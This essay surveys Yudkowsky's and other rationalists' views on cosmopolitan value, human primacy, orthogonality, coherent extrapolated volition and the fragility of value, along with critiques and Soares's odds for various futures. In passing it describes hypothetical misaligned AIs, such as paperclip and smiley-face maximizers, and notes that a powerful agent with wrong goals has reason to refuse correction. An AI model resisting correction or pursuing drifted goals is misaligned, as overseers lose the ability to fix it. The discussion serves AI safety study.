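# Yudkowsky and the rationalists on cosmopolitan value and human primacy

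## The question and the positions on it

Cosmopolitan value and human primacy are two ideas from a long-running argument about the far future. If engineers one day build minds much more capable than human ones, those minds could decide what happens on Earth and beyond it for a very long time. The argument is about whether humans should stay in charge forever, hand over to the new minds, or do something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, gives an answer in two parts that seem at first to conflict.

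In *Value is Fragile*, an essay posted on 29 January 2009, Yudkowsky had no objection to a galactic civilization of beings who look nothing like him and whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand. He wrote that this is how the future looks if things go right. But he also holds that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail, because losing a single part of those values can ruin the whole.

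Each half has opponents. Successionists, who think that replacing humanity with AI would be acceptable or good, reject the warning. Mindplex's review *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025) describes smarter successors as grandchildren and their rise as a cosmic destiny. Daniel Faggella, who heads an AI market-research firm, wants a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should want it to take over. Supporters of human primacy want humans to keep control of the future, and the strictest want unmodified humans to keep it permanently. This strict form excludes both AI successors and rule by posthumans, minds descended from humans or created by them that differ greatly from people today. Yudkowsky would accept posthumans, and alien or artificial minds too, if they did something worthwhile with the future. Many of the rationalists,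 the writers and readers who gathered around his essays, agree with him, including his co-author Nate Soares, who has estimated the odds of several such futures.

The middle position also has critics on the human side. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres (2025) accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind their concern for AI safety. The claim that they hid it is hard to reconcile with an essay that has been public since 2009, though their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does confine the hopeful part of their view to a footnote. Mindplex quotes the footnote as saying that life from Earth, including superhuman AI, should eventually "go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder."

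Yudkowsky worked out most of this on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of reasoning that he and the economist Robin Hanson began in 2006. The two also debated there in 2008 how suddenly superhuman AI might arrive. Yudkowsky's posts became the initial content of LessWrong, a discussion forum that opened in 2009. One series of posts, the Fun Theory sequence of December 2008 to January 2009, deals with what would make a very long and very free future worth living in. *Value is Fragile* came at the end of that sequence. It states a conclusion more than it proves one, since Yudkowsky estimated that the full case for it would include 75% of what he had written for the blog.

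### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky started out much closer to the successionists. As a boy he read a sentence by the novelist Vernor Vinge about a coming "singularity", a point past which smarter-than-human minds would make the world impossible for people to understand. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post from 1998, he recalled knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In *Sites*, a mailing-list message of 18 November, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay with an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

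In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) predicted that any goals programmers simply imposed on an AI would gradually disappear as it grew smarter. He reasoned that a mind that keeps redesigning itself also keeps re-examining its goals. Once it dropped an arbitrary goal, that goal would never return, because nothing outside the goal supported it, but the mind could work out a rationally justified goal again. He thought that moral questions had true answers and that a superintelligence would be better at finding them. He gave an 85% chance that, above some level of intelligence, rational goals were certain to prevail, at least in AIs that humans could design.

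Yudkowsky did not promise that anyone would enjoy the result. On the same page, he said the "ultimate good" might turn out to mean breaking humanity down for spare atoms, and that he had no idea whether it would. He trusted a superintelligence to be right, but not necessarily to be kind. A year later, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, answered a correspondent who wanted to hold back the singularity until he could become superintelligent himself. Yudkowsky replied that delay made a ruinous war more likely and that no individual had a serious chance of becoming superintelligent first. He concluded that people should build a superhuman AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed an institution to bring about the singularity, and the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence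 Research Institute, followed in July 2000.

In about 2008 he went back over these years in a series of essays. *My Childhood Death Spiral* traces the mistake to his own case. He had built his code of ethics with his intelligence, so more intelligence ought to mean better ethics, and superintelligence ought to mean "supermorality". *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs an argument from 1997 which he had thought inescapable. Suppose that life has meaning with probability *p*, and that an action *a* is then worth *V(a)*. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of the action is

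*p* × *V(a)* + (1 − *p*) × 0,

and the second term can never change which action comes out best. So one may as well act as if life has a meaning. Humans have failed to find out what it is, and the right thing to do is to build a mind that can.

The cancelling step is sound arithmetic, and the older Yudkowsky points out that it would work equally well if every outcome were worth 100. The problem is in the last step, where his younger self pictured "should" as a force that binds any mind that discovers it, and assumed without noticing that this force was what people mean by "right". Without that assumption, there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to look for *V*, or to act on it if it found it.

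Yudkowsky warns that he was working from memory and could not bear to reread his old pages, but they support his account. *Singularity Analysis* contains the same cancelling step, in a remark on the chance that life is meaningless. By *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he was treating benevolence as something designers have to build in. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he dates the real break to when he grasped the general idea of an optimization process, a system that pushes the world toward certain outcomes whether or not they are good.

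### Why intelligence does not settle goals

His later view depends on a distinction between terminal values, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental values, which it wants as a means to something else. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* illustrates this with freedom and happiness. An AI with little power that cares only about happiness might give people more freedom, because free people tend to be happier. With enormous power, the same AI would have better ways to produce happiness, such as manufacturing brains and fixing them at maximum happiness. It would then have no reason to give people freedom, which it valued only as a means to happiness.

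Yudkowsky replaced his youthful claim with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence can have practically any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, from an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, describes hypothetical aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would still eat and do research along the way. If people who want the money can solve this problem, so can a mind that wants paperclips for their own sake.

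Arbital argues that a paperclip-making AI would not come to see its goal as pointless on reflection, because it would judge any change to its goals by the number of paperclips that would result. It would therefore reject a change toward kindness. Arbital compares the AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to murder people, because he would judge the pill by his current values. In his 1998 argument, the young Yudkowsky had instead imagined a mind that reviews its goals from no particular standpoint.

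Some philosophers reply that a creature with such ends would not count as intelligent or rational. They can define the words that way, but safety depends on what the creature can do, which the definition does not limit. A deeper objection is that moral knowledge might by its nature motivate anyone who has it. This view contradicts the orthogonality thesis, and its defenders have to explain what a paperclip-making AI would be unable to do or predict. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, including kind ones, and not about which ones engineers are likely to build.

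The paperclip maximizer, the best-known example in this literature, has a misleading name. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* defines it as an agent whose satisfaction rises in proportion to the number of paperclips that ever exist, multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky meant an AI whose makers try to give it some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to any human. The "paperclips" could be tiny molecular squiggles. Many readers instead picture a factory owner who orders an AI to make paperclips and gets far more than he wanted.

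Such an AI is misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers would want on reflection. Misalignment can also start from something that sounds pleasant. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes an AI that is trained to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

### Cosmopolitan value

Yudkowsky uses "cosmopolitan" in close to its literal sense, a citizen of the cosmos. The outlook comes from a historical pattern in which people met others whose ways seemed repugnant or baffling, then later took them into their moral concern and found that they had good things of their own. Looking back, people call this moral progress. A cosmopolitan learns from this pattern and accepts that a strange being's life may have value even before seeing what that value is.

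Someone who has taken that lesson to heart will suspect that anyone who refuses to let AIs build whatever civilization they like is repeating the old prejudice against a new target. Yudkowsky replies that he accepts the lesson. He grew up on the same science fiction about mistreated robots and misunderstood aliens, and he would welcome a weird civilization of non-organic beings who enjoyed their days in ways he could not follow. But a paperclip maximizer would not build one. He predicts that if his critics could see and fully understand what it did with the galaxies, they would be as horrified as he is. So the two sides disagree about what will happen, not about how wide moral concern should be.

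This description is fair for some opponents. The Mindplex reviewer predicts that any superintelligence will have a wider range of values than humans have, with room for compassion, and would presumably be sorry if that turned out to be false. The description does not fit a successionist who prized sheer capability and did not mind if nobody was there to experience anything. Such a person could watch the paperclips spread without horror, and would have a plain conflict of values with Yudkowsky.

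It is also unclear how far the historical pattern extends, because the strangers of the past were all human and had the same evolved emotions beneath their unfamiliar customs. *Value is Fragile* argues that the wish to embrace many kinds of mind is itself a value, which some humans hold and a paperclip maximizer does not. On this view, people who want a wonderful and mysterious universe have to ensure that this wish keeps shaping the future, because nothing else will produce such a universe.

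### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligence should do also relies on the test of what people would think if they really understood. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had matured further together. Yudkowsky explains the individual case with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his decision but would not help him. A CEV-guided AI would correct in the same way for ignorance, haste and desires that people wish they did not have, and would then act only where the corrected wishes of many people agree. The strength and clarity of those wishes matter as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and settled wish of 10% could block a weak and confused preference of 60%. The AI would also need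 less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is meant to avoid freezing present-day values. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence with their own ideals and committing the future to glorious deaths in battle. Under CEV, they could have outgrown that idea.

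The project would give equal weight to the extrapolated wishes of all living humans. This looks like human primacy by another route, and Arbital explains why mammals, or all thinking beings everywhere, get no vote. It argues that if people would come to care about animals after enough thought, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway, whereas giving every mammal a vote would lock in what may be a mistake. An alien's extrapolated wishes might be as foreign to ours as a parasitic wasp's. Living people are also the ones who can object to the project now, so "everyone alive" is a natural group for rivals to agree on. A commenter on the page doubts this last argument, saying that one could as easily weight people by their present influence or include everyone who has ever lived. The commenter adds that equal shares would sharply cut the influence of the researchers, investors and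 regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

A human electorate could also fail the cosmopolitan test. In Arbital's hypothetical example, 90% of people, even after all that reflection, would endorse a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. Yudkowsky tentatively proposes giving the project's contributors a vote, based on their extrapolated wishes, to approve or veto the result as a whole. After a veto, the AI would repeat the exercise, leaving out the parts of anyone's will that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the contributors vetoed that result too, the AI would shut down. This gives the contributors a privilege that the equal vote was supposed to deny them, though it is only a veto.

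In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed CEV as the initial goal for a Friendly AI. Arbital explains that he later came to think it far too hard for a first attempt at superintelligence, and in a note added there in 2023 he doubted that humans at their present level of intelligence should try it at all. CEV would not commit anyone to permanent human rule, because people's extrapolated wishes might favor sharing the future with other minds or becoming very different minds themselves. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky pictured a good superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, recede into the background like a law of nature, and vanish once people no longer needed it. He added that he could not program this picture in directly, because it was only one human's opinion.

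## A mind that lacks one human value

Few people would expect a good future from a paperclip maximizer, which shares none of our values. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that a mind could share nearly all of our values and still produce a worthless future. This claim is known as the fragility of value.

### The three thought experiments

Yudkowsky first imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, our wish to avoid repeating the same thing. The mind finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, as far into space as it can reach.

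Next he imagines a mind that wants the feelings people most enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. He thinks the future would have been good if the mind had pursued the real things along with the feelings.

In the last case, by contrast, a mind makes genuine discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. If it is possible, he thinks its universe might as well not exist.

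These cases are not equally convincing. Few people would see much good in a universe where nobody experiences anything. The other two futures are full of pleasure, and a hedonist, who thinks that only the quality of experience matters, could call either excellent. Yudkowsky's verdict on those two depends on values that many people share but some reject.

### The argument step by step

Put in order, Yudkowsky's reasons are roughly these:

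1. Valuable things appear only when some agent that values them acts to produce them.
2. Our idea of a worthwhile future, with novelty, real achievement and someone to enjoy them, comes from values that human brains hold because of how our species happened to evolve.
3. Other minds do not acquire these values just by being intelligent.
4. So if no powerful agent holds these values, nobody works to bring about what they favor. Nobody restores them either, because only an agent that already had them would want them back.
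5. Matter that nobody arranges for the sake of these values almost never satisfies them by accident.
6. For several of these values, a future that lacks just that one is nearly worthless, however well it does on the rest.
7. So unless the goals that shape the future inherit human values reliably and in detail, it will contain almost nothing of worth.

Step 3 restates the orthogonality thesis. Steps 1 to 5 apply only to a future that has lost all human values, and step 6 extends the conclusion to futures that keep most but not all of them.

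Step 1 is too strong if it means that nothing good happens by accident. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* points out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide unintentionally. The reply is that industry mass-produces only a few of the possible molecules, so any particular one is unlikely to be among them. Yudkowsky similarly compares his opponents to people who keep finding new reasons why their lottery ticket will win.

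Robin Hanson raised a more awkward example: humanity. Evolution had no aims, yet it produced creatures with human values, and Hanson asked whether the universe had just been lucky. Yudkowsky replied that people judge evolution's path by the values it gave them, so the path looks fortunate to them. This explains why we like the result, but it also means accepting that a process with no aims has produced valuable things at least once, so Step 1 is better read as a claim about odds.

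### Why boredom is not universal

One might hope that any intelligent mind would get bored. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes how every adaptive organism must choose between exploitation, taking actions with known benefits, and exploration, trying new actions in case they are better. A mind that never explored would miss most of what it could achieve, so boredom looks useful to any mind.

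Yudkowsky answered this in *In Praise of Boredom*, eleven days before the essay on fragility. He argues that boredom is only one way to make a creature explore. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, and people now want novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control. The taste is also selective. People do not tire of breathing or of learning from evidence, and they would not find an old video-game level new just because its pixels had changed color. They want novelty at a level between these, where there is something to learn.

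An ideal optimizer can explore without a taste for novelty. Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximizer to put a lot of effort into research early on, while always using the best method it has found so far. As discoveries become rarer and less useful, it would do less research and make more paperclips.

An example shows how strong the pull toward repetition is. Suppose a mind rates every experience from 0 to 100, with untried experiences spread evenly over that range. After 1,000 trials, it can expect its best experience to rate about 99.9, while the next untried one will rate 50 on average. Repeating the best one a billion times would total about 99.9 billion points, about twice the 50 billion expected from a billion new experiences.

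The mind would do slightly better to explore for longer first. If it tries *k* experiences and spends the rest of *T* turns on the best of them, it can expect to fall short of a perfect score by about

50*k* + 100*T*/*k*,

which is smallest when *k* = √(2*T*). For a billion turns, that means about 45,000 trials, or less than 0.005% of the time. The longer the future, the smaller the share that goes to anything new.

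Someone who gives an experience credit only the first time would score the same future at about 50,000 points, all from the original 1,000 trials, because the billion repeats would count for nothing. That is a millionth of what constant novelty would have earned. This result depends on how quickly repeats lose their value. If each repeat kept 1% of its worth, the repeating mind would reach about 2% of the novelty-seeker's score, and if each kept 60%, it would score higher than the novelty-seeker.

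A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* suspected that Yudkowsky was describing his own boredom rather than humanity's, since plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Another replied that those people's lives still change a good deal, and that they would find the sameness of a single video game unbearable.

Others insisted that every efficient agent shows boredom while it has yet to try most of its options. In 2011 Yudkowsky accepted that ideal agents would settle on one way to balance exploring and exploiting, but he said that balance leads to a future that people would find boring and worthless. The 45,000 trials in a billion turns show how both claims can be true.

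### When one loss ruins everything

Whether step 6 is true depends on how the parts of a good future combine. A future might have ten components of value, each scored from 0 to 1 and all starting at 1. Losing one lowers the total by a tenth if the scores are added with equal weight, but reduces it to zero if they are multiplied. A future might also be only as good as its weakest component.

| How the scores combine | One falls to 0 | One falls to 0.5 | All ten fall to 0.9 |
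|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

So the argument has to assume that some components are worth little without each other, and that no amount of the rest makes up for the missing one. It also has to assume that a component nearly disappears once the mind in charge stops caring about it. That is plausible for a very powerful mind, because anything it does not value takes up matter and energy it could use for something else. The component could still survive if it happened to be useful to that mind.

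Yudkowsky says that more than one component works like this, but that "Not every single blow will shatter all value". In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would destroy "most of the expected value of the Future", rather than all of it.

Consciousness fits the multiplying model best, since a joy that nobody feels seems to be worth nothing. Boredom fits if repeating a good experience adds almost no value. Contact with reality fits least well, because a deceived mind can still be happy.

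Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) uses the multiplying model to argue that very good futures are a narrow target. It treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. Even a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034.

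This supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future against the best that humanity could feasibly achieve, and they grant that a future far short of that could still be wonderful. Yudkowsky describes a future "whose loss you wouldn't mourn."

Their way of measuring value also lets readers test their own views. It sets extinction, with no worthwhile successor, at zero and the best feasible future at 1. Someone who thinks a future is worth 3% of the best should therefore be willing to give it up for a 4% chance of the best and a 96% chance of extinction. A reader who would not give up a world of endlessly repeated bliss at those odds does not believe that repetition destroys 97% of its value.

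### How wrong is slightly wrong?

The AI researcher Katja Grace objected in 2019 that the standard examples leave out an entire value, which is more than a small mistake. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. Machine-learning systems learn the idea of a face from examples, and although they get it slightly wrong, most of what they produce looks very much like a face. She guessed that values learned this way would also be much closer to ours than values somebody tried to write down.

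Yudkowsky has also applied the claim to small mistakes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness began to mutate, the value created by an AI that followed it would fall off rapidly. This claim is much broader than the three thought experiments can support.

One good reply to the comparison with faces is that a face generator produces typical faces, but a powerful optimizer looks for whatever scores highest on its goals, which may be nothing like the examples it learned from. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, with no other constraints, they tend to get noise. Another reply is that "slightly" depends on who is measuring, since two ideas of a good life could be almost the same to an AI and disastrously different to us.

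Grace also doubted that the AI's first set of values would be final. If AI gradually takes over more of the world's work, people can keep correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. Laws and social pressure already partly restrain corporations and political movements that do not share most people's values. She admitted that this situation is already alarming. Critics answered that such checks work because nobody today is stronger than everyone else combined.

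A reviewer of Grace's essay thought that both sides were arguing about an incomplete question. Fragility measures how much worse the outcome gets when somebody changes the goals of whoever is in control, so it depends on which change they make and how that control works. The same flawed goals might do little harm in an agent that accepts a good enough outcome and great harm in one that tries to maximize. Someone who expects a single all-powerful maximizer and someone who expects many limited systems can therefore disagree about fragility without disagreeing about human values.

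Some errors do little harm even under the most extreme optimization. Let *u* be the true value of a possible world and *u*′ the AI's estimate of it, and suppose the two never differ by more than a small amount *ε*. The AI picks the world with the highest *u*′. At worst, *u*′ is too high by *ε* for that world and too low by *ε* for the truly best one, so the AI's choice is at most 2*ε* worse than the best. A disaster requires the estimate to be badly wrong for some possible worlds and the AI to end up in one of them. An estimate that is good in familiar situations could still be badly wrong in the strange ones that only a superintelligence could create.

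*On the fragility of values* uses this idea to distinguish omitting a value from adding one. Its model has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and the world is worth only as much as the lowest of them. If programmers forget autonomy, the AI never raises it above zero, so the world is worth nothing. If they include every component but accidentally add an extra goal worth between 0 and 1 point, the AI will never give up more than one point of human value for it. The world will still be good if one point is a small loss.

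The extra goal has to be limited, because an AI that also wanted paperclips and valued each additional one as much as the last could give up all hundred components for enough of them. The programmers also have to get all of human value right before they add anything, which is the part Yudkowsky thinks is hard.

One commenter on the post argues that the fragility comes from trying to install values all at once. People who try to memorize a twelve-digit phone number before writing it down will probably get it wrong, but they can easily get it right by writing down each digit as they hear it and asking about any they missed. Children acquire decent values through years of correction. Gradual correction only helps if the AI keeps accepting it, and a powerful agent with the wrong goals has a reason to refuse.

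### Other people's values

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) argues that if small differences in values are so dangerous, it is not obvious why only AIs should worry us. He thinks the best general argument for fragility is that two sets of values can agree about familiar cases but disagree when someone searches a much larger space of possibilities for the best one. The world that is best by one set may then be no better than a random one by the other, whether or not either set belongs to an AI.

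Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine, which simulates any experience its user wants. If Yudkowsky is right that such futures are nearly worthless, those friends are paperclip maximizers relative to him. Even people who share a philosophy can want very different futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering. They support many of the same charities, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Taken to the extreme, this reasoning implies that people could not trust even their own future selves, whose values might shift slightly after reading a book.

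Carlsmith does not hold this view, and he says Yudkowsky does not either. He thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips. But anyone who trusts humans and not AIs needs a reason for the difference, and the usual one is that humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Coherent extrapolated volition depends on a good deal of such agreement. Carlsmith calls the claim that humans would agree a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that if it is true, even a global dictator might have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future, by working out what is good and coming to want it.

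Carlsmith suspects that much of the trouble comes from the scenario, in which one agent controls the whole universe and optimizes as hard as it can. Hardly anyone would be safe to put in that position. People with different values live together now partly because none of them has that much power. A commenter on his essay adds that if every powerful being with different values made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, and it does not seem to be.

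Later in 2024, he looked more closely at how much of the danger comes from extreme optimization. If an AI values paperclips, even mild optimization is dangerous, because a world run mainly for paperclips has little room for people. Extreme optimization matters more when the AI's values are closer to human ones. An AI with a slightly skewed idea of honesty and helpfulness might act much like a properly honest and helpful one until it had the power and the motive to push that idea to an extreme.

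He also found values that are not fragile in this way. Someone who wants there to be at least one paperclip loses nothing to a paperclip maximizer. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering can be content with a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks. If an agent cares even a little about how things go by other people's standards, it may leave them a lot, especially if its own wants are easy to satisfy.

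He was less sure that dividing power would help. If many AIs split the universe and each optimized its own share, the result could be paperclips in one galaxy and staples in the next, which is hardly better for us than paperclips everywhere. Many people feel that a world of rivals who must bargain and coexist would turn out better. He thought this intuition was worth exploring but had not found a strong argument for it. In *An even deeper atheism*, he had already concluded that those who hold decent values do not need to rule the world, but do need enough power to protect those values.

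## Enhanced humans, aliens and misaligned AI compared

Yudkowsky has hopes for posthumans, and in the Fun Theory sequence he tried to work out what would make their lives good. In 2022, Nate Soares estimated how well the future would go under enhanced humans, ordinary humans, aliens and misaligned AI.

### What a good posthuman life needs

Yudkowsky summed up the sequence in *31 Laws of Fun*, posted on 26 January 2009, three days before *Value is Fragile*. The laws are advice for novelists who want to describe a world where people might want to live. He asks them to picture an ordinary day for someone who has been there a while, because a heaven without work sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant but may be dull two months later.

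*High Challenge* starts from the prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. But good games take effort, so players will want programs to help them when they get stuck. Eventually everyone would be staring at a screen that says "YOU WIN" forever. Yudkowsky would rather remove drudgery to make room for better challenges. He thinks people care about how they reach a goal as well as about the result. One commenter objected that the result already includes their memories of getting there, but that works only for someone who would be just as happy with false memories.

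Challenges also have to stay new. In "Complex Novelty", Yudkowsky argues that smarter minds get bored sooner, because they learn all they can from an experience more quickly, but can also take on challenges they could not have understood before. He wants people to grow smarter rather than stay at today's level of intelligence forever. They should grow fast enough to make sense of their past and slowly enough to get used to their new abilities.

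"Emotional Involvement" adds that events should have lasting consequences, and that one superb video game after another does not make a life story. A reader replied that something does carry over, because players learn from games and compete or cooperate in them. That is a fair reply, but the reader still accepts that in a good life something must carry over from one experience to the next.

People should also plan their own lives. In "Free to Optimize", Yudkowsky suggests a world with stable rules that are the same for everyone, rather than one where a higher power arranges each person's life. "Amputation of Destiny" warns that most people would not enjoy living alongside vastly superior beings who made them unnecessary. Either those beings should keep out of the way or people should change so that they no longer mind. This helps explain why Yudkowsky pictured a good superintelligence receding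 into the background.

The last of these principles concerns other minds. "Interpersonal Entanglement" says that other people are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and that sympathy makes dealing with them different from operating a machine. Artificial perfect partners would make life simpler, which Yudkowsky considers a step in the wrong direction.

None of this requires a human body or brain. Yudkowsky allows for minds being altered to enjoy new kinds of challenge, though he advises changing the environment before minds and preferring small changes to large ones. He expects a better world to shock us at first, as ours would shock Benjamin Franklin. A commenter asked how we know Franklin would be wrong to be horrified. Coherent extrapolated volition is one attempt to answer such questions.

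Aliens might have quite different ideas of a good life. In *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella Yudkowsky published in early 2009, a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters have art, loyalty and a strong sense of right and wrong, but their morality centers on eating most of their conscious children. The Superhappies want to end all suffering and propose to alter humans so that they no longer feel pain. Readers can recognize duty in the Babyeaters and compassion in the Superhappies without wanting either species to run the universe.

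### Seven outcomes and their odds

Soares estimated the odds in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), which Rob Bensinger assembled and expanded from a draft and conversations. The essay sorts possible futures by what happens to the part of the universe that life from Earth could reach.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future realizes at least 95% of its potential value |
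| Weak Utopia | It falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilizations |
| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
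| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not as bad as Strong Dystopia |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

He considered four scenarios. In the first, humans solve every problem involved in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. In the second, "unboosted" humans carry on forever without advanced AI or radical intelligence enhancement. In the third, a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and takes over. In the fourth, humans build a misaligned superintelligence. The table also includes his odds for a special case in which unboosted humans never lose control to aliens or alien AI.

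Each cell gives Soares's odds, with the rounded percentage in brackets. The symbol ~0 means more than zero but less than 0.5%.

| Scenario | Strong Utopia | Weak Utopia | Pretty Good | Conscious Meh | Unconscious Meh | Weak Dystopia | Strong Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | 1 (nearly 100%) | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
| Unboosted humans | 1 (3%) | 5 (15%) | 7 (21%) | 5 (15%) | 14 (42%) | 1 (3%) | ~0 |
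| Random aliens with aligned superintelligence | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 40 (43%) | 20 (22%) | 25 (27%) | 5 (5%) | ~0 |
| Misaligned AI | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 1 (10%) | 9 (90%) | ~0 | ~0 |
| Unboosted humans, never overtaken | 10 (14%) | 50 (68%) | 2 (3%) | 5 (7%) | 5 (7%) | 1 (1%) | ~0 |

Soares calls the numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff" and expects some to be inconsistent. He gave them because words like "likely" would have been even less informative. Since the percentages are so rough, only the large gaps between rows mean much.

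As a commenter pointed out, the top row is close to true by definition, because it assumes that people have solved all the problems. It is not an estimate of how likely they are to do so. Another commenter roughly halved the odds of a good outcome, because people might build an aligned AI and then use it so unwisely that competition ruins everyone.

### What the odds say about permanent human rule

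In the row for unboosted humans, Soares combines a 20% chance that humans keep control, a 50% chance that evolved aliens take over, and a 30% chance that misaligned AI built by aliens takes over. He assumes that humans without superintelligence could not defend themselves against either.

His case for expecting aliens starts from how early humans appeared. If life hardly ever evolves, our species could have arisen at almost any suitable time in the universe's history. If it evolves easily, expanding civilizations will eventually claim all the resources, so new species can only appear early. Humans seem to have appeared early by cosmic standards, which he treats as weak to moderate evidence that aliens exist. He guesses the nearest are more than 100 million light-years away.

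Almost all the hope for unboosted humans comes from the 20% chance that they keep control. In that case they have an 82% chance of at least a Weak Utopia, compared with about 2% under aliens and almost none under misaligned AI. Weighting these by the chances of each gives

0.2 × 82% + 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 0% ≈ 17%,

which is close to the 18% in the table.

Soares is therefore fairly optimistic about ordinary humans who are left alone. He thinks they would eventually do much of what a superintelligence would have done, but "the long way." Even so, he gives them only a 14% chance of a Strong Utopia, because limiting intelligence closes off most of what minds could explore. On these numbers, unmodified humans who try to rule permanently will probably lose control and, if they keep it, will probably miss much of what the future could offer.

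The favorable row also leaves out the downsides of enforcing such a rule. Soares imagines that we live in a simulation whose operator keeps blocking the forbidden technologies. Otherwise, he would assume that a permanent dictatorship was blocking them. His optimism depends on people being free to leave a failing society and start another elsewhere, which a government trying to prevent AI everywhere might not allow.

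The 80% chance of losing control is easier to dispute. A commenter cited Robin Hanson's estimate that humans will not meet aliens for about 500 million years, and argued that humans could nearly reach the limits of technology within a million. If so, unboosted humans would have much better prospects than the table shows. But the commenter's plan includes raising human intelligence in every generation, so it would not keep people as they are. The plan also makes the loss from a long delay look small, since waiting 500 years would forfeit only a tiny share of the reachable resources. Soares supports delaying superintelligence until people can align it, and objects only to giving it up permanently.

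### Why misaligned AI ranks below aliens

Soares gives aliens about a 46% chance of a future that is Pretty Good or better, and misaligned AI almost no chance. His reasons concern how minds get their goals, and he doesn't object to minds being made of silicon.

Evolution favors creatures that leave descendants over many generations, and their design has to fit in a small genome. Intelligent species have probably also had to live in societies. Soares expects these pressures to give aliens some goals that we would vaguely recognize, though not necessarily human values. Developers train an AI on whatever makes it capable fastest, so he thinks its goals are less likely to overlap with ours. He argues that rewarding AIs for multiplying would not fix this, because their designs differ too much from brains and their artificial environment would differ from nature in other ways. He admits that he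 is generalizing from one species and could easily be wrong.

Soares also thinks that consciousness is largely an accident of human evolution, and that a mind can be very capable without it. To show that powerful optimization does not require thought, he imagines a machine that takes random actions and resets time unless the universe fills with paperclips. It never plans or learns, but the only history that remains is one in which it succeeded. A commenter replied that the remaining history would more likely be one in which something broke the machine. Soares agreed that the reset mechanism would have to be practically invulnerable. The example shows that optimization can in principle occur without consciousness, but not how often it does.

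Soares offers only guesses about how common consciousness is among aliens and AIs, and says he has not given the full argument behind them. He puts the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious at 1:2 or 1:3. He is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of a large, random set of superintelligent AIs would be conscious.

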